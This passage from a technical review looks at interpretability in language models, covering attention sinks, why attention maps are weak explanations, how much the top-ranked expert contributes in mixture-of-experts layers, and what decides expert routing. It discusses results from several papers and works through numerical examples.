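| First 4 and last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and last 1,020 | 5.60 |

The model collapsed without the first four tokens, but it mattered little what those tokens were. Discarding them removes a large part of the softmax's denominator, so the remaining weights all grow, as they did in the small example. The first tokens pass the necessity test here, but it would be wrong to conclude that the book's opening words influenced the prediction. Not every model collapses, and the same treatment raised Falcon-7B's perplexity only from 12.12 to 17.90.

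Xiao and colleagues attribute attention sinks to the requirement that softmax weights sum to one. Even when no token is useful to a head, its weights must still sum to one, and the first token is available to every later position. Adding a constant to the softmax denominator removes this requirement, because the constant acts like an extra token whose value vector is zero. The learned term in the gpt-oss models works in much the same way.

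In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured how common sinks are in the Llama 3.1 models by counting the heads that gave the first token an average weight above 0.8. These made up 46% of the 1,024 heads in the smallest model, 73% of 5,120 in the middle one and 78% of 16,128 in the largest. For such heads, the top token is almost always the first one, so naming it gives no information about the particular input.

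One head in Gemma 7B shows how a sink can be useful. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker (at least until the text is long enough for softmax weights to spread out). An attention map would be bright in both cases. But the start marker's value vector is the shortest and the apostrophe's is the longest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and does very little otherwise.

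Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much information the tokens exchange. Changing "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B affected the other tokens' vectors much more when they had removed the start marker. They also trained small models of about 120 million parameters. If a start marker had always come first in training, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Otherwise, the model used whatever token came first as its sink, and adding or omitting a marker made almost no difference.

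Some sinks may not be empty, however. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent evidence that sinks carry global information that affects the output. Sinks also differ between heads. *Surgery* (2026) shows a strong sink in one head of Llama3-8B-Instruct and a weak one in another, so the value vectors have to be checked in each head to tell whether its sink is empty.

### Many heads and mixed positions

Drawing a single attention map of a transformer requires combining the weights from all its heads, usually by taking each token's average or maximum. The two methods can pick different top tokens. Suppose one of six heads gives a token a weight of 0.9 and the other five give it 0.05, while a second token gets 0.1 from the first head and 0.3 from each of the others. The first token has the higher maximum (0.9 against 0.3), but the second has the higher average (0.27 against 0.19).

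Depth causes a more serious problem, because after the first layer each position already contains information from other tokens. Suppose a review ends with "dull" and a period. In the second layer, the last position puts 0.7 of its weight on the period and 0.3 on "dull". But in the first layer, the period's position had taken 0.8 of its content from "dull" and only 0.2 from itself, while the position of "dull" had kept its own content. If we ignore everything except these weights, the share of the output that comes from "dull" is

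0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86

even though the period is the most attended token in the second layer.

Real transformers have many more such paths. Barbero and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much a small change in one token can affect another position after the last layer. For each path between the two through the layers, they multiply the attention weights along it, after summing the weights over heads and including a term for the residual stream. The bound is the sum of these products over all paths, times a constant that grows with depth. The actual effect also depends on the value vectors and the feed-forward layers.

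Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out exactly what attention leaves out in a simpler case. Their classifier has one attention layer with several heads, followed by a linear layer. With one head, a token's contribution to the final score is

αₜ (w · vₜ)

where αₜ is its attention weight, vₜ is its value vector and w is the vector that the linear layer uses to turn the blend into a score. An attention map shows only αₜ. It leaves out the factor w · vₜ, which can be zero or negative, so the map can't distinguish a word that supports the prediction from one that opposes it.

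They compared attention with methods that explain a trained model from the outside. One is LIME, which deletes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. They proved that for a long document with no repeated words, LIME's score for a word is approximately

(3/2) w · (αₜvₜ − α′ₜv′ₜ)

where α′ₜ and v′ₜ are the weight and value vector of the placeholder that replaces deleted words. LIME therefore measures how the word's contribution differs from the placeholder's. If the placeholder happens to contribute the same amount, the word gets a score near zero however much it contributes, so the choice of placeholder matters.

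The gradient also includes the effect of w. Its formula multiplies everything by αₜ, which helps explain why gradients and attention sometimes agree. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME provide more useful information than the attention weights alone. Their proofs cover only a single layer, and they warn that the approximation errors could accumulate in deeper models.

### The argument that the critics were mistaken

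Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, defend attention against the objection that many different weights give the same output. If a text has more tokens than the value vectors have dimensions, some changes to the weights leave the blend unchanged. Naim and Asher use a projection to keep only the part of the weights that affects either the blend or the total of the weights, and call the result efficient attention. Any two sets of weights with the same blend and the same total therefore have the same efficient attention.

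They tested this on four of the datasets from 2019, using Wiegreffe and Pinter's type of model. Efficient attention gave almost exactly the same predictions as the original weights. When original models and trained adversaries made similar predictions, their efficient weights were also similar. Switching to very different efficient weights changed the predictions. They conclude that attention does have a causal role and can support a faithful explanation.

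This answers the complaint about uniqueness, but it doesn't help someone who wants to name the top token. Suppose four tokens have values that are single numbers:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Original weight | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Efficient weight | 0.386 | 0.344 | 0.302 | −0.032 |

Both sets of weights sum to one and give a blend of 0.63. But the projection makes token 1 the top token instead of token 2, and it gives 30% of the weight to a token that the model gave almost no weight. It also produces a negative weight, which Naim and Asher claim to prove can't happen.

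For given value vectors, the efficient weights contain the same information as the blend, so they are unique, and their success at reproducing predictions follows from the algebra. The experiments show that the blend matters, which the critics had not denied, but they don't show that the token with the largest weight is sufficient or necessary. Naim and Asher argue that the mathematics applies to modern transformers, but they didn't test any.

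### Using attention to predict the effect of removal

More recently, researchers studying large models have used attention weights to predict the results of ablation, rather than assuming that the weights are explanations. Ablation means removing part of the input and measuring how the output changes.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduces AT2, a method for finding which parts of a text a language model relied on. AT2 treats the attention weights from different heads as separate features and learns how to combine them to predict the effect of removing a given source. Its attributions were about as good as those from earlier methods that need much more computation. This is good evidence that attention weights in large language models contain information about which sources are necessary to the output. However, that information is in a learned combination of many heads, so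 the result doesn't support picking the most attended token in a single attention map.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model that reasons about images. For each head, it averages the attention weights from each stretch of the model's reasoning to each region of the image. A model with 32 layers of 36 heads gives 1,152 numbers per stretch and region, and a learned estimator uses them to predict the effect of blocking the region. Collecting the weights takes almost no extra computation, so the attributions can appear as the model writes the text.

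The estimator learns only from cases where the model's final answer was correct. Its accuracy on those cases may not carry over to wrong answers, which are often the ones people most want explained.

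## How much the top expert contributes to a mixture-of-experts layer

A mixture-of-experts layer usually runs between two and eight routed experts for each token. We call the one with the highest router score the leader and the others the later experts, although they all run in parallel. Explaining the layer by its leader alone assumes that the leader represents the whole set. Researchers have tested this by comparing vectors, by swapping experts in trained models and by training models that use fewer experts. Their results seem to conflict, mainly because the tests measure different things.

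### The case for the leader

Chaudhari and colleagues make the strongest case that the top expert is enough. For each token in each of DeepSeekMoE's 27 expert layers, they compared the layer's input vector plus the top expert's output with the same vector plus the outputs of all six selected experts. The cosine similarity between the two, which can range from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction), was high throughout the model and reached 0.95 in some layers. Using one routed expert instead of six raised perplexity by only 5% on the three kinds of text they tested.

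A 5% rise in perplexity is a loss increase of about 0.05 nats (the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms). That is small for a model that has dropped five of its six routed experts, but not negligible. Whole-batch load balancing, described earlier, improved perplexity by 1.6%, and its developers considered that a real gain. It is not entirely clear what rose by 5%, since the paper's plot shows normalized log perplexity. If the logarithm rose by 5%, the loss of a model that started at 2 nats would have risen by 0.10 nats.

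The cosine is weaker evidence, because both hidden states include the vector that entered the layer. Suppose that vector is (10, 0, 0), the leader adds (0, 1, 0), and all six experts together add (0, −1, 2). The hidden states are then (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 2), with a cosine of 0.96. But the cosine between the two updates is −0.45, so the leader's update points partly against the layer's full update. Leaving out every expert would give a higher cosine, 0.98. Chaudhari and colleagues don't report this no-expert baseline, so we can't tell how much of their 0.95 comes from the leader.

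The same applies to the example described at the start, in which the top expert alone and the full layer led to roughly the same next-word guess. The incoming vector might have led to that guess without any expert.

### How evenly routers spread the weight

In at least one widely used model, the top expert has far less than all the gate weight, so for most tokens the basic bound alone can't show that the top route's error is small. Qwen3-30B-A3B selects eight of 128 experts and rescales their weights to sum to one. *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) averaged these weights by rank over 1.5 billion tokens. At layer 30 of 48, the average weight was 0.231 for the top expert, 0.169 and 0.137 for the next two, and 0.074 for the eighth.

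*Certain Head, Uncertain Tail* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the instruction-tuned version's router scores before rescaling. Averaged over all layers, the score fell by more than 3.9 percentage points between the first- and fifth-ranked experts, but by less than 1.5 points between the fifth and the thirty-second. The router therefore scores a few experts clearly above the rest and gives nearly equal scores to the next few dozen, most of which it doesn't select.

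They also found that when five models always chose the most probable next token, they answered hard science and math questions about as accurately with the top half of their usual experts. But when many answers per question were sampled from two of the models, the chance that at least one was right fell when only about half the experts ran. Whether half the experts are enough therefore depends on the measure, and in a model that usually runs eight experts, half is still four.

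Averages hide differences between layers and models. *From Score Distributions to Balance* (2025) describes three patterns in the expert scores of Mixtral, which runs two of eight experts. One expert may score far above the rest, several may be nearly tied at the top, or the scores may be spread smoothly over many experts.

*MoE-Sieve* (2026) compares two ways to rank a layer's experts, by how often the router selects them and by the total gate weight they receive. It measures the overlap between the top quarters of the two rankings as the number of experts in both divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.981 for OLMoE but 0.646 for a DeepSeek model, which suggests that DeepSeek's router often selects experts at very low weights. *Ban&Pick* (2025) notes that Qwen3 rescales the selected weights and DeepSeek-V2 does not, so raw weights are hard to compare across these two families.

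A simple approximation shows what such weights imply for the output. If all expert outputs are equally long and at right angles to one another, the cosine between the leader's output and the blend is

g₁ / √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₖ²)

This cosine is about 0.61, an angle of 53 degrees, for a token with the average weights from layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B. It is 0.97 for a Mixtral token with weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

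The same approximation predicts how the output's length changes. With its original weight of 0.231, the Qwen leader alone would give an output 0.61 times as long as the blend. Rescaling its weight to 1 would make the output 2.6 times as long as the blend. *RScale* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approximation to predict, token by token, how dropping experts changes the length. The corrections estimated from data followed the prediction closely in five models, even though real expert outputs are not exactly at right angles to each other.

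The length of the layer's output vector greatly affects accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, which consists of hard multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 83.6% with all its selected experts. Dropping some of them and rescaling the rest lowered the score to 22.2%, averaged over five rules for choosing which to drop. Correcting the average and spread of the layer outputs for each token raised it to 64.9%. A test that runs only the top expert may therefore fail partly because the output has the wrong length, regardless of what the missing experts would have added.

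### Weight, length and direction

The approximation assumes that the experts' output vectors have equal length, but a selected expert's output may be close to zero. As with attended tokens, the size of an expert's contribution is its weight times the length of its output vector.

Engineers who shrink models by removing experts have adopted this measure. *REAP the Experts* (2025) scores each expert by the average length of its contribution over the tokens for which it is active. *KEEP* (Kleinegger and Alistarh, 2026) uses a version of the same score and describes selection frequency and router weights alone as bad indicators of what an expert contributes.

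In Mixtral, gate weight seems to be a good indicator of how much an expert contributes. *HOBBIT* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.99 between an expert's gate weight and the length of its contribution. The contribution is the expert's output multiplied by its gate weight, so the two would be correlated even if output length were unrelated to weight. Still, a correlation this high suggests that output lengths vary too little to change the ranking of experts often.

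Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, found that routers usually select experts with longer output vectors. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) found that vectors inside the experts, before the activation function, were longer in selected experts than in unselected ones in every layer of OLMoE, but its results were mixed for a Qwen and a DeepSeek model. Both papers compare selected experts with unselected ones, so neither shows whether the top expert's output is longer than those of the other selected experts.

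Length ignores direction, which Zhuo and colleagues take into account. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer's output. This is a separate network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few learned features, here chosen from about a million. The strength of an active feature is the inner product of the layer's output with a fixed vector w, plus a constant. Since the layer's output is a weighted sum, the inner product splits exactly into one term per expert:

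gⱼ (w · Eⱼ)

For every active feature on every token, they kept the positive terms, divided each by their sum, and sorted the resulting shares from largest to smallest. The table gives the averages at layer 30.

| Rank | Gate weight | Share of a feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.169 | 0.185 |
| 3 | 0.137 | 0.115 |
| 8 | 0.074 | 0.005 |

One expert typically supplies about half of the total positive contribution to a feature. This alone does not justify a top-route explanation, because the two columns are sorted separately, and the router may rank that expert fifth. Different features of the same token may also have different main contributors, in which case no single expert would dominate the layer's output.

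Sorting also exaggerates the concentration. If eight experts had equal weights and their contributions to a feature were drawn at random from an exponential distribution, the largest share would average 0.34, although each expert's average share would be 0.125. Zhuo and colleagues compare the shares with the gate weights, but not with such a random baseline. Their result shows that gate weights are a poor guide to which experts supply a given feature, which is a separate reason to look beyond the weights.

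Kleinegger and Alistarh report an even higher concentration, but they added up contributions over a whole prompt rather than for a single token. In three recent models, the top quarter of a layer's experts accounted for 84–94% of the total contribution length. A quarter of the experts in a Qwen3.6-35B-A3B layer is 64 experts, so the figure is little evidence of whether one of them can represent the eight that run on each token.

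### Adding later experts and replacing the leader

The most direct test is to change which experts run and measure how the model's predictions change. Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, did this at three layers in each of OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE, using a mix of web text, Python code, scientific articles and chat.

The first test kept the router's selection fixed, started with the top expert alone, and added the other selected experts one at a time in order of router score. It measured how much the next-token loss fell after each addition. If the top expert were sufficient, adding the others would not reduce the loss.

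Adding an expert lowered the loss in 24 of the 39 cases. In the other 15, the 95% confidence interval for the change included zero, so the added expert may have helped slightly, harmed slightly or had no effect. Additions helped in 17 of 21 cases in OLMoE and all three in Mixtral, but in only four of 15 in DeepSeekMoE, where no expert after the third made a detectable difference.

In their second test, they replaced either the top expert or all the lower-ranked experts with other experts and compared the damage. This comes closer to testing whether the top expert is necessary. Replacing the top expert did more damage in seven of nine settings.

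The table gives both results in nats. The middle columns show how much loss the later experts recovered, and the last column shows how much more the loss rose from replacing the top expert than from replacing all the later experts. The totals are sums of the separate additions.

| Model | Layer | Recovered by the second expert | Recovered by all later experts | Extra damage from replacing the leader |
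|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE | 7 of 28 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.037 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 14 of 28 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 28 of 28 | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.114 |
| Mixtral | 8 of 32 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Mixtral | 16 of 32 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| Mixtral | 32 of 32 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| OLMoE | 4 of 16 | 0.009 | 0.022 | 0.028 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 16 | 0.010 | 0.025 | −0.013 |
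| OLMoE | 16 of 16 | 0.091 | 0.231 | −0.085 |

The last layer of OLMoE is by far the worst case for a top-route explanation. The second expert recovers 0.091 nats there, and each further expert recovers less, down to 0.003 for the eighth. Together, these seven lower-ranked experts recover 0.231 nats, so using only the top expert in this one layer would raise perplexity by 26%. Replacing them also raises the loss by 0.085 nats more than replacing the top expert does. Of the layers tested in each of the three models, the model's last layer showed the largest total recovery, and no later expert layer can compensate for an error there.

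The replacement results are harder to interpret than the additions. Tian and colleagues don't say which experts served as replacements, and they report only the difference in damage between replacing the leader and replacing later experts. A difference of 0.01 nats could mean 0.02 against 0.01, or 0.50 against 0.49. A replacement also removes one output and adds another, so some of the damage may come from the new expert rather than from the loss of the old one. The leader's replacement may do more harm simply because it takes over a larger weight. Since Mixtral has only one later expert, its three settings compare the first expert with the second, not with a group.

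These results partly support explaining the layer by its top expert. Chaudhari and colleagues ran their single-expert test on DeepSeekMoE, the same model in which Tian and colleagues found that most of the later experts added nothing detectable. Generalizing from that model to experts in other models would have led to a wrong conclusion about OLMoE.

The effect sizes are harder to reconcile. Using only the top expert raises DeepSeekMoE's loss by an average of 0.012 nats per layer in the three layers tested. If these layers were typical and the increases added up, using only the top expert in all 27 expert layers would raise loss by about 0.31 nats and perplexity by 37%, not 5%. Counting the last layer's unusually large increase only once still gives about 17%. Increases in different layers need not add up, and the two papers used different text. They may also have scaled the top expert's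 output differently, since neither reports the weight it had when it ran alone. Even so, the 5% figure should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### Overlapping inputs and different outputs

One might expect the experts to divide a token among themselves, with the leader handling the main part of its hidden state and each later expert handling a part that the others miss. Tian and colleagues tested this idea on the experts' inputs. For each expert, they collected the hidden states that the router had sent to it and found the 128 directions that best captured them. They could then calculate how much of a new token's hidden state lay outside the directions covered by a given set of experts. An expert's novelty is the share of this remainder that it covers when it joins the set:

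novelty = (remainder before − remainder after) / remainder before

If the leader leaves 0.50 of the hidden state uncovered and adding the second expert reduces this to 0.40, the second expert's novelty is 0.20.

By a separate measure, the experts' directions overlap heavily. In six models, two experts' sets of directions were about as far apart as one expert's overall set and the set for a small neighborhood of its own inputs. The ratio of the first distance to the second ranged from 0.78 to 1.06. It would have been much larger than 1 if the experts had divided the inputs cleanly.

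The router doesn't pick at random among these overlapping experts, though. In all 39 comparisons across OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE, the selected expert had a higher average novelty than the best-scoring expert the router had passed over. But this advantage was smaller when novelty was measured against the experts the router had actually ranked higher than when it was measured against substitutes for them. In DeepSeekMoE, the advantage averaged 0.026 with the actual higher-ranked experts and 0.084 with substitutes. If the router chose experts to fill one another's gaps, the advantage should have been larger with the actual experts. Tian and colleagues call this pattern coherent overlap, in which the router picks several experts that all suit the token and so tend to cover the same parts of it.

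Later experts can do different work from the top expert even when their inputs overlap, because each expert transforms its input in its own nonlinear way. The measure covers only the inputs, so a high overlap does not show that naming the top expert is enough. Suppose two experts both respond only to the first coordinate of the hidden state, t, and one outputs (t, 0) while the other outputs (0, t²). Their inputs overlap completely, but their outputs are at right angles and neither expert can replace the other. This is consistent with the additions, where later experts often improved predictions although they covered little that was new.

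### Training with one expert or two

Changing which experts run in a trained model puts the top expert at a disadvantage, because it was trained in combination with others. A model trained from the start to use one expert per token might not need the others. Tian and colleagues therefore trained two versions of a small six-layer model with about 27 million parameters. One version ran one of four experts for each token, and the other ran two of eight experts that were half as wide. Both had nearly the same number of parameters and did the same amount of computation per token.

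The version with two experts had a lower loss in all three pairs of training runs. The difference averaged 0.102 nats (5.124 against 5.225) and ranged from 0.100 to 0.105. The models were tiny and trained on only 20 million tokens, so the benefit could be different in a commercial-scale model. Some of the advantage may also come from having more options for processing each token rather than from blending, since there are 28 possible pairs of eight experts but only four ways to pick one of four.

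This experiment tests which design is better, not whether an explanation of an existing model is accurate. The loss after adding or replacing experts is more relevant to accuracy because it shows whether the rest of the model uses what the later experts add. Similarity between vectors is the weakest of the three tests because a small difference may affect the next layers more than a large one.

### Experts that run on every token

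A ranking by gate weight leaves out shared experts, so the word "top" becomes ambiguous when a layer has them. DeepSeekMoE and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B have two per layer, GLM-4.7-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have one, and OLMoE, Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B have none. Zhu and colleagues write the hidden state after such a layer as

x′ = x + α(g₁E₁ + … + gₖEₖ) + y_shared

where x is the vector entering the layer, α is a fixed scaling factor and y_shared is the output of the shared experts. If α is 1, the leader has a weight of 0.25, and every expert's output is equally long, a single shared expert contributes a vector four times as long as the leader's.

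This also changes what the DeepSeekMoE results mean. Chaudhari and colleagues largely set the shared experts aside, reasoning that they capture common knowledge, and Tian and colleagues kept both of them running. Reducing the number of routed experts to one doesn't by itself turn off the shared ones, so "a single expert" in these tests probably means one routed expert plus two shared ones. The shared experts may partly explain why DeepSeekMoE loses so little without its later experts, but they can't fully explain it, because Mixtral has no shared experts and adding its second expert also recovered very little.

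Neither paper reports the norms of the shared experts' outputs. Measuring them would put shared and routed experts on the same scale, and might show that a shared expert, which the router does not select, contributes the most in many layers.

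## What decides which experts a token is sent to

The word "expert" suggests that each expert handles a particular subject, such as medicine or law. If that were true, naming the top expert would also identify the kind of knowledge behind an answer. Researchers usually check this by running texts on different subjects through a model and counting how often the router selects each expert. The counts differ greatly between subjects in some studies and hardly at all in others.

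### Early reports

Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, tested whether Mixtral's experts, eight per layer, specialize by subject. Using text from the Pile, a large collection divided by source, they measured how often each expert in the first, middle and last layers was selected for each source. To their surprise, the proportions were very similar for arXiv papers written in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a set of synthetic math problems differed, and only marginally. Expert selection was more clearly related to the form of the text. For example, the word "self" in Python code often went through a single expert, as did the tokens for indentation.

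In *OpenMoE*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared several possible explanations using their own model, which had 32 experts per expert layer. The experts specialized little by source of text or by programming language, but more by natural language. In TED talks in 12 languages, tokens in both forms of written Chinese went more often to experts 5 and 16, while Japanese and Korean tokens went more often to expert 14. The strongest pattern was by individual token. The token "ed" went to the same few experts whether it ended "preferred" or "led", and Xue and colleagues concluded that the router relied mainly on the token's identity and hardly at all on its context.

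*OLMoE* reached a different conclusion about subjects. It gives the percentage of each source's tokens that reach each expert, which would be 12.5% if the router used all 64 experts evenly. In the first layer, one expert received nearly 100% of the arXiv tokens, while the router spread general web text much more evenly. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite the DeepSeek-V3 report for a similar result from comparing expert use across text from different domains.

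By OLMoE's measure, Mixtral's experts each received close to 25% of the tokens from every source, the share an even split would give. *OLMoE* and Xue et al. both suspect that Mixtral's developers made its experts by copying part of an existing model, which would have left the experts too similar to specialize much. So some of the disagreement probably comes from a real difference between models.

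### How word frequencies can look like subjects

Xue and colleagues found that expert 21 received more tokens from code and math than from other text. But the tokens it received most often included the equals sign and the line break, which are common in both code and math. A router can therefore send an expert more tokens from some subjects than from others without responding to the subject itself.

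To see how, write expert e's share of the tokens in subject d as

F(e | d) = Σₓ f(x | d) · r(e | x, d)

where f(x | d) is how common token x is in that subject, and r(e | x, d) is how often x goes to expert e there. If the router used only the token's identity, r would be the same in every subject, but F would still vary because f does. Suppose an expert receives 90% of equals signs and 10% of all other tokens. If 5% of the tokens in some code are equals signs, the expert receives 14% of that code, compared with 10% of a novel that has none.

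The *OLMoE* report links differences in routing between domains to vocabulary. One expert in the seventh layer tends to receive terms of measurement such as "GHz" and is active on both arXiv and GitHub. Another tends to receive family words such as "daughter" and is among the three most active experts on books. This suggests that vocabulary causes the domain differences, but the causation could also run the other way, since an expert that responded to stories in general would receive many family words. To separate the two explanations, we would have to compare where the same token is sent in texts on different subjects.

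Lasy and colleagues measured how well a token's identity alone predicts which experts it is sent to. For each token in the vocabulary, they recorded which experts it was usually sent to, then used this record to predict the router's selections on new text. The F1 score was 0.564 in layer 11 of OLMoE but only 0.296 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b. Predicting that every expert is selected would score about 0.22 in either model if the router used its experts evenly. Adding the previous token raised the scores to 0.633 and 0.356. A predictor that used features of the hidden state, which includes much more of the context, scored 0.740 and 0.730.

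The token's identity also matters more in some layers than in others. In gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers, the score from the token alone was 0.472 in layer 4, 0.296 in layer 12 and 0.369 in layer 20. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for pieces of code generated from the same opening text. Different tokens had an expert overlap of about 0.09 in the first layer and 0.223 in a middle layer, where it was about 14 times the level expected by chance. Shared context therefore seems to affect routing most in the middle of the model.

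That paper suggests that Xue and colleagues missed the role of context because they did not separate the layers. This can't be the whole explanation, since Xue and colleagues reported no significant differences across layers. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick think OpenMoE had too little training. The 8-billion-parameter OpenMoE model was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, compared with 5 trillion for OLMoE, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

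### Why similar hidden states get similar experts

A linear router computes the experts' scores as Rh, where h is the hidden state, so any effect of subject, vocabulary or context has to reach it through h. For two tokens i and j, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove that

‖Rhᵢ − Rhⱼ‖ ≤ ‖RΠ‖ · ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖R(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

Here Π is a projection that keeps only the main directions of the hidden states in a sample of text, and I − Π keeps the rest. The factor ‖RΠ‖ is the most that the router can stretch any vector in the main directions. The difference between two tokens' scores is at most a fixed multiple of the difference between their hidden states, plus a remainder that is small if the hidden states lie almost entirely in the main directions. The proof splits hᵢ − hⱼ into these two parts, applies R to each, and uses the fact that the length of a sum of two vectors is at most the sum of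 their lengths.

They checked this on the middle layer of each of five models, using 16 passages of web text and comparing every pair of tokens. When two hidden states were close, their scores were always close. When the hidden states were far apart, the scores were sometimes far apart and sometimes not, so the plotted points form a triangle. DeepSeek-V2-Lite is the one model where they plotted the bound alongside the actual differences in score, and the differences were far below the bound. The bound therefore guarantees that tokens with very similar hidden states get similar scores, but it is a poor estimate of the score difference for other tokens.

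They say in their abstract that similar hidden states are both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but the triangle shows that similarity is not necessary. This is because OLMoE's router turns a hidden state of 2,048 numbers into 64 scores, so the hidden state can change in at least 1,984 independent directions without affecting any score.

Two tokens with similar scores may not get the same experts either. If their score vectors are a distance d apart, the gap between any two experts' scores can differ by up to √2 · d between the tokens. The tokens are certain to get the same k experts only if, for one of them, the lowest-scoring selected expert outscores the best unselected one by more than √2 · d. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only the 1,200 main directions out of 2,048 on 50,000 tokens of math text. The top-scoring expert mostly stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert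 changed for more than 40% of tokens. A frequency count that treats all selected experts alike therefore includes many near-ties.

The argument also explains how expert use can differ between subjects even if the router has learned nothing about subjects. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared 100 passages of general web text with 100 passages of math. Pairs of passages with similar hidden states used similar experts, and pairs from different collections tended to have less similar hidden states. The explanation also fits an older experiment in *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024), which routed whole passages instead of single tokens. A router with frozen weights divided the text much as a trained one did. The division by topic was weak in both cases, and it disappeared with token-by-token routing.

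### Same word, same question, different experts

If hidden states determine the routing, one word should reach different experts in different contexts, because the attention layers mix the context into the word's hidden state. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick put "apple" into an everyday sentence and into a programming context and recorded the experts it used in gpt-oss-20b. The two sets overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. They found a similar pattern for a six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical contexts.

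A second experiment used solutions to 30 competition math questions written by 60 models. For each solution, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the routing in each of three mixture-of-experts models. They measured the overlap between two solutions as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. Solutions to the same question by different models overlapped by about 60%, no more than solutions to different questions by the same model. Two solutions to the same question by the same model overlapped much more.

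This is good evidence that the style of a solution affects routing about as much as the particular question does. It is weaker evidence against specialization by subject, because all 30 questions were about math. An overlap of 60% means that two sets of the same size have three quarters of their experts in common. The overlap expected by chance depends on the size of the sets. Two random sets would overlap by 33% if each contained half the experts and by 67% if each contained four fifths.

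The third experiment compared routing on a prompt with routing on the answer. The prompts came in pairs, such as requests to explain the same concept in plain language and in mathematical language, or to solve the same problem in two human languages. In Ling-mini, an instruction-tuned model, the two prompts in each pair used nearly the same experts. Once the model began to answer, the similarity stayed high for some pairs and fell sharply for others, and nothing in the prompt routing indicated which would happen. There were only a few pairs, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that routing on a prompt can fail to predict routing on the answer.

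In an extreme case, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon used almost identical experts in the last layers of gpt-oss-20b. The overlap shrank as the model wrote its answer to the exam question. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect this happens because gpt-oss begins every answer with the same formatting tokens, so the last layers are computing the same output whatever the prompt is about. Removing the chat formatting reduced the effect, and ERNIE-4.5, a model without a reasoning stage, didn't show it. The *OLMoE* report similarly finds that routing in later layers follows the token the model is about to predict more closely than the token it has just received.

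### A standing committee of experts

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that a few experts do much of the work on every subject. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, and grouped the subjects into nine domains such as physics, humanities, and business and law. For each question, they recorded the router's weights over all the experts at the last token. Then, in each layer, they

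1. averaged each expert's weight within each domain and ranked the experts;
2. kept those that ranked in the top k in more than 80% of the domains, which means at least eight of the nine;
3. selected from these the experts with the best trade-off between a high average rank and a stable one, leaving out any expert that another beat on both.

They call the result the layer's standing committee. The table summarizes their figures for all the layers of the three models.

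| Model | Layers | Committee size | Share of routing weight | Average share | Layers with more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 16 | 1–3 | 14.5–44.0% | 26% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 26 | 1–4 | 20.4–70.5% | 43% | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 1–5 | 14.2–67.0% | 36% | 5 |

These shares are large for so few experts, since three experts out of 64 would have less than 5% of the weight if the router spread it evenly. But the committees capture the majority of the weight in only 15 of the 90 layers, although Wang, Xu and colleagues say they do so consistently.

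Wang, Xu and colleagues studied what the committees do by looking at which tokens repeatedly reached the same member in at least three domains. These were mostly words that structure a question, such as "Which" and "Suppose", and common function words such as "the" and "in". Chemical symbols, biomedical terms and financial jargon were routed to many other experts, depending on the context. They conclude that the committee handles reasoning and syntax while the remaining experts supply knowledge of particular domains. The routing pattern fits this, but it doesn't show what any of these experts compute.

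The choice of the last token may explain much of the stability. Multiple-choice prompts usually end with the same cue for an answer, and the model always answers with one of the same few letters. If these prompts also ended with a shared cue, both the input token and the likely output token were nearly the same in every domain, so we would expect similar experts.

A supplementary test on web text in ten languages suggests that the committees' membership depends on the corpus more than the concentration of weight does. In the 14 layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite for which Wang, Xu and colleagues list results, small committees again appeared, with 12% to 66% of the weight. Only 8 of their 28 members also belonged to the same layer's committee on MMLU, and in six of the layers the two committees shared no members.

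### Languages differ at the ends and share the middle

Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, used translations to separate meaning from vocabulary. They ran the same passages in English and other languages through four models. They averaged the router's weights over all the tokens in each passage, because routing varies too much between tokens for a single one to be representative. They then measured how far each translation's average was from the English original's.

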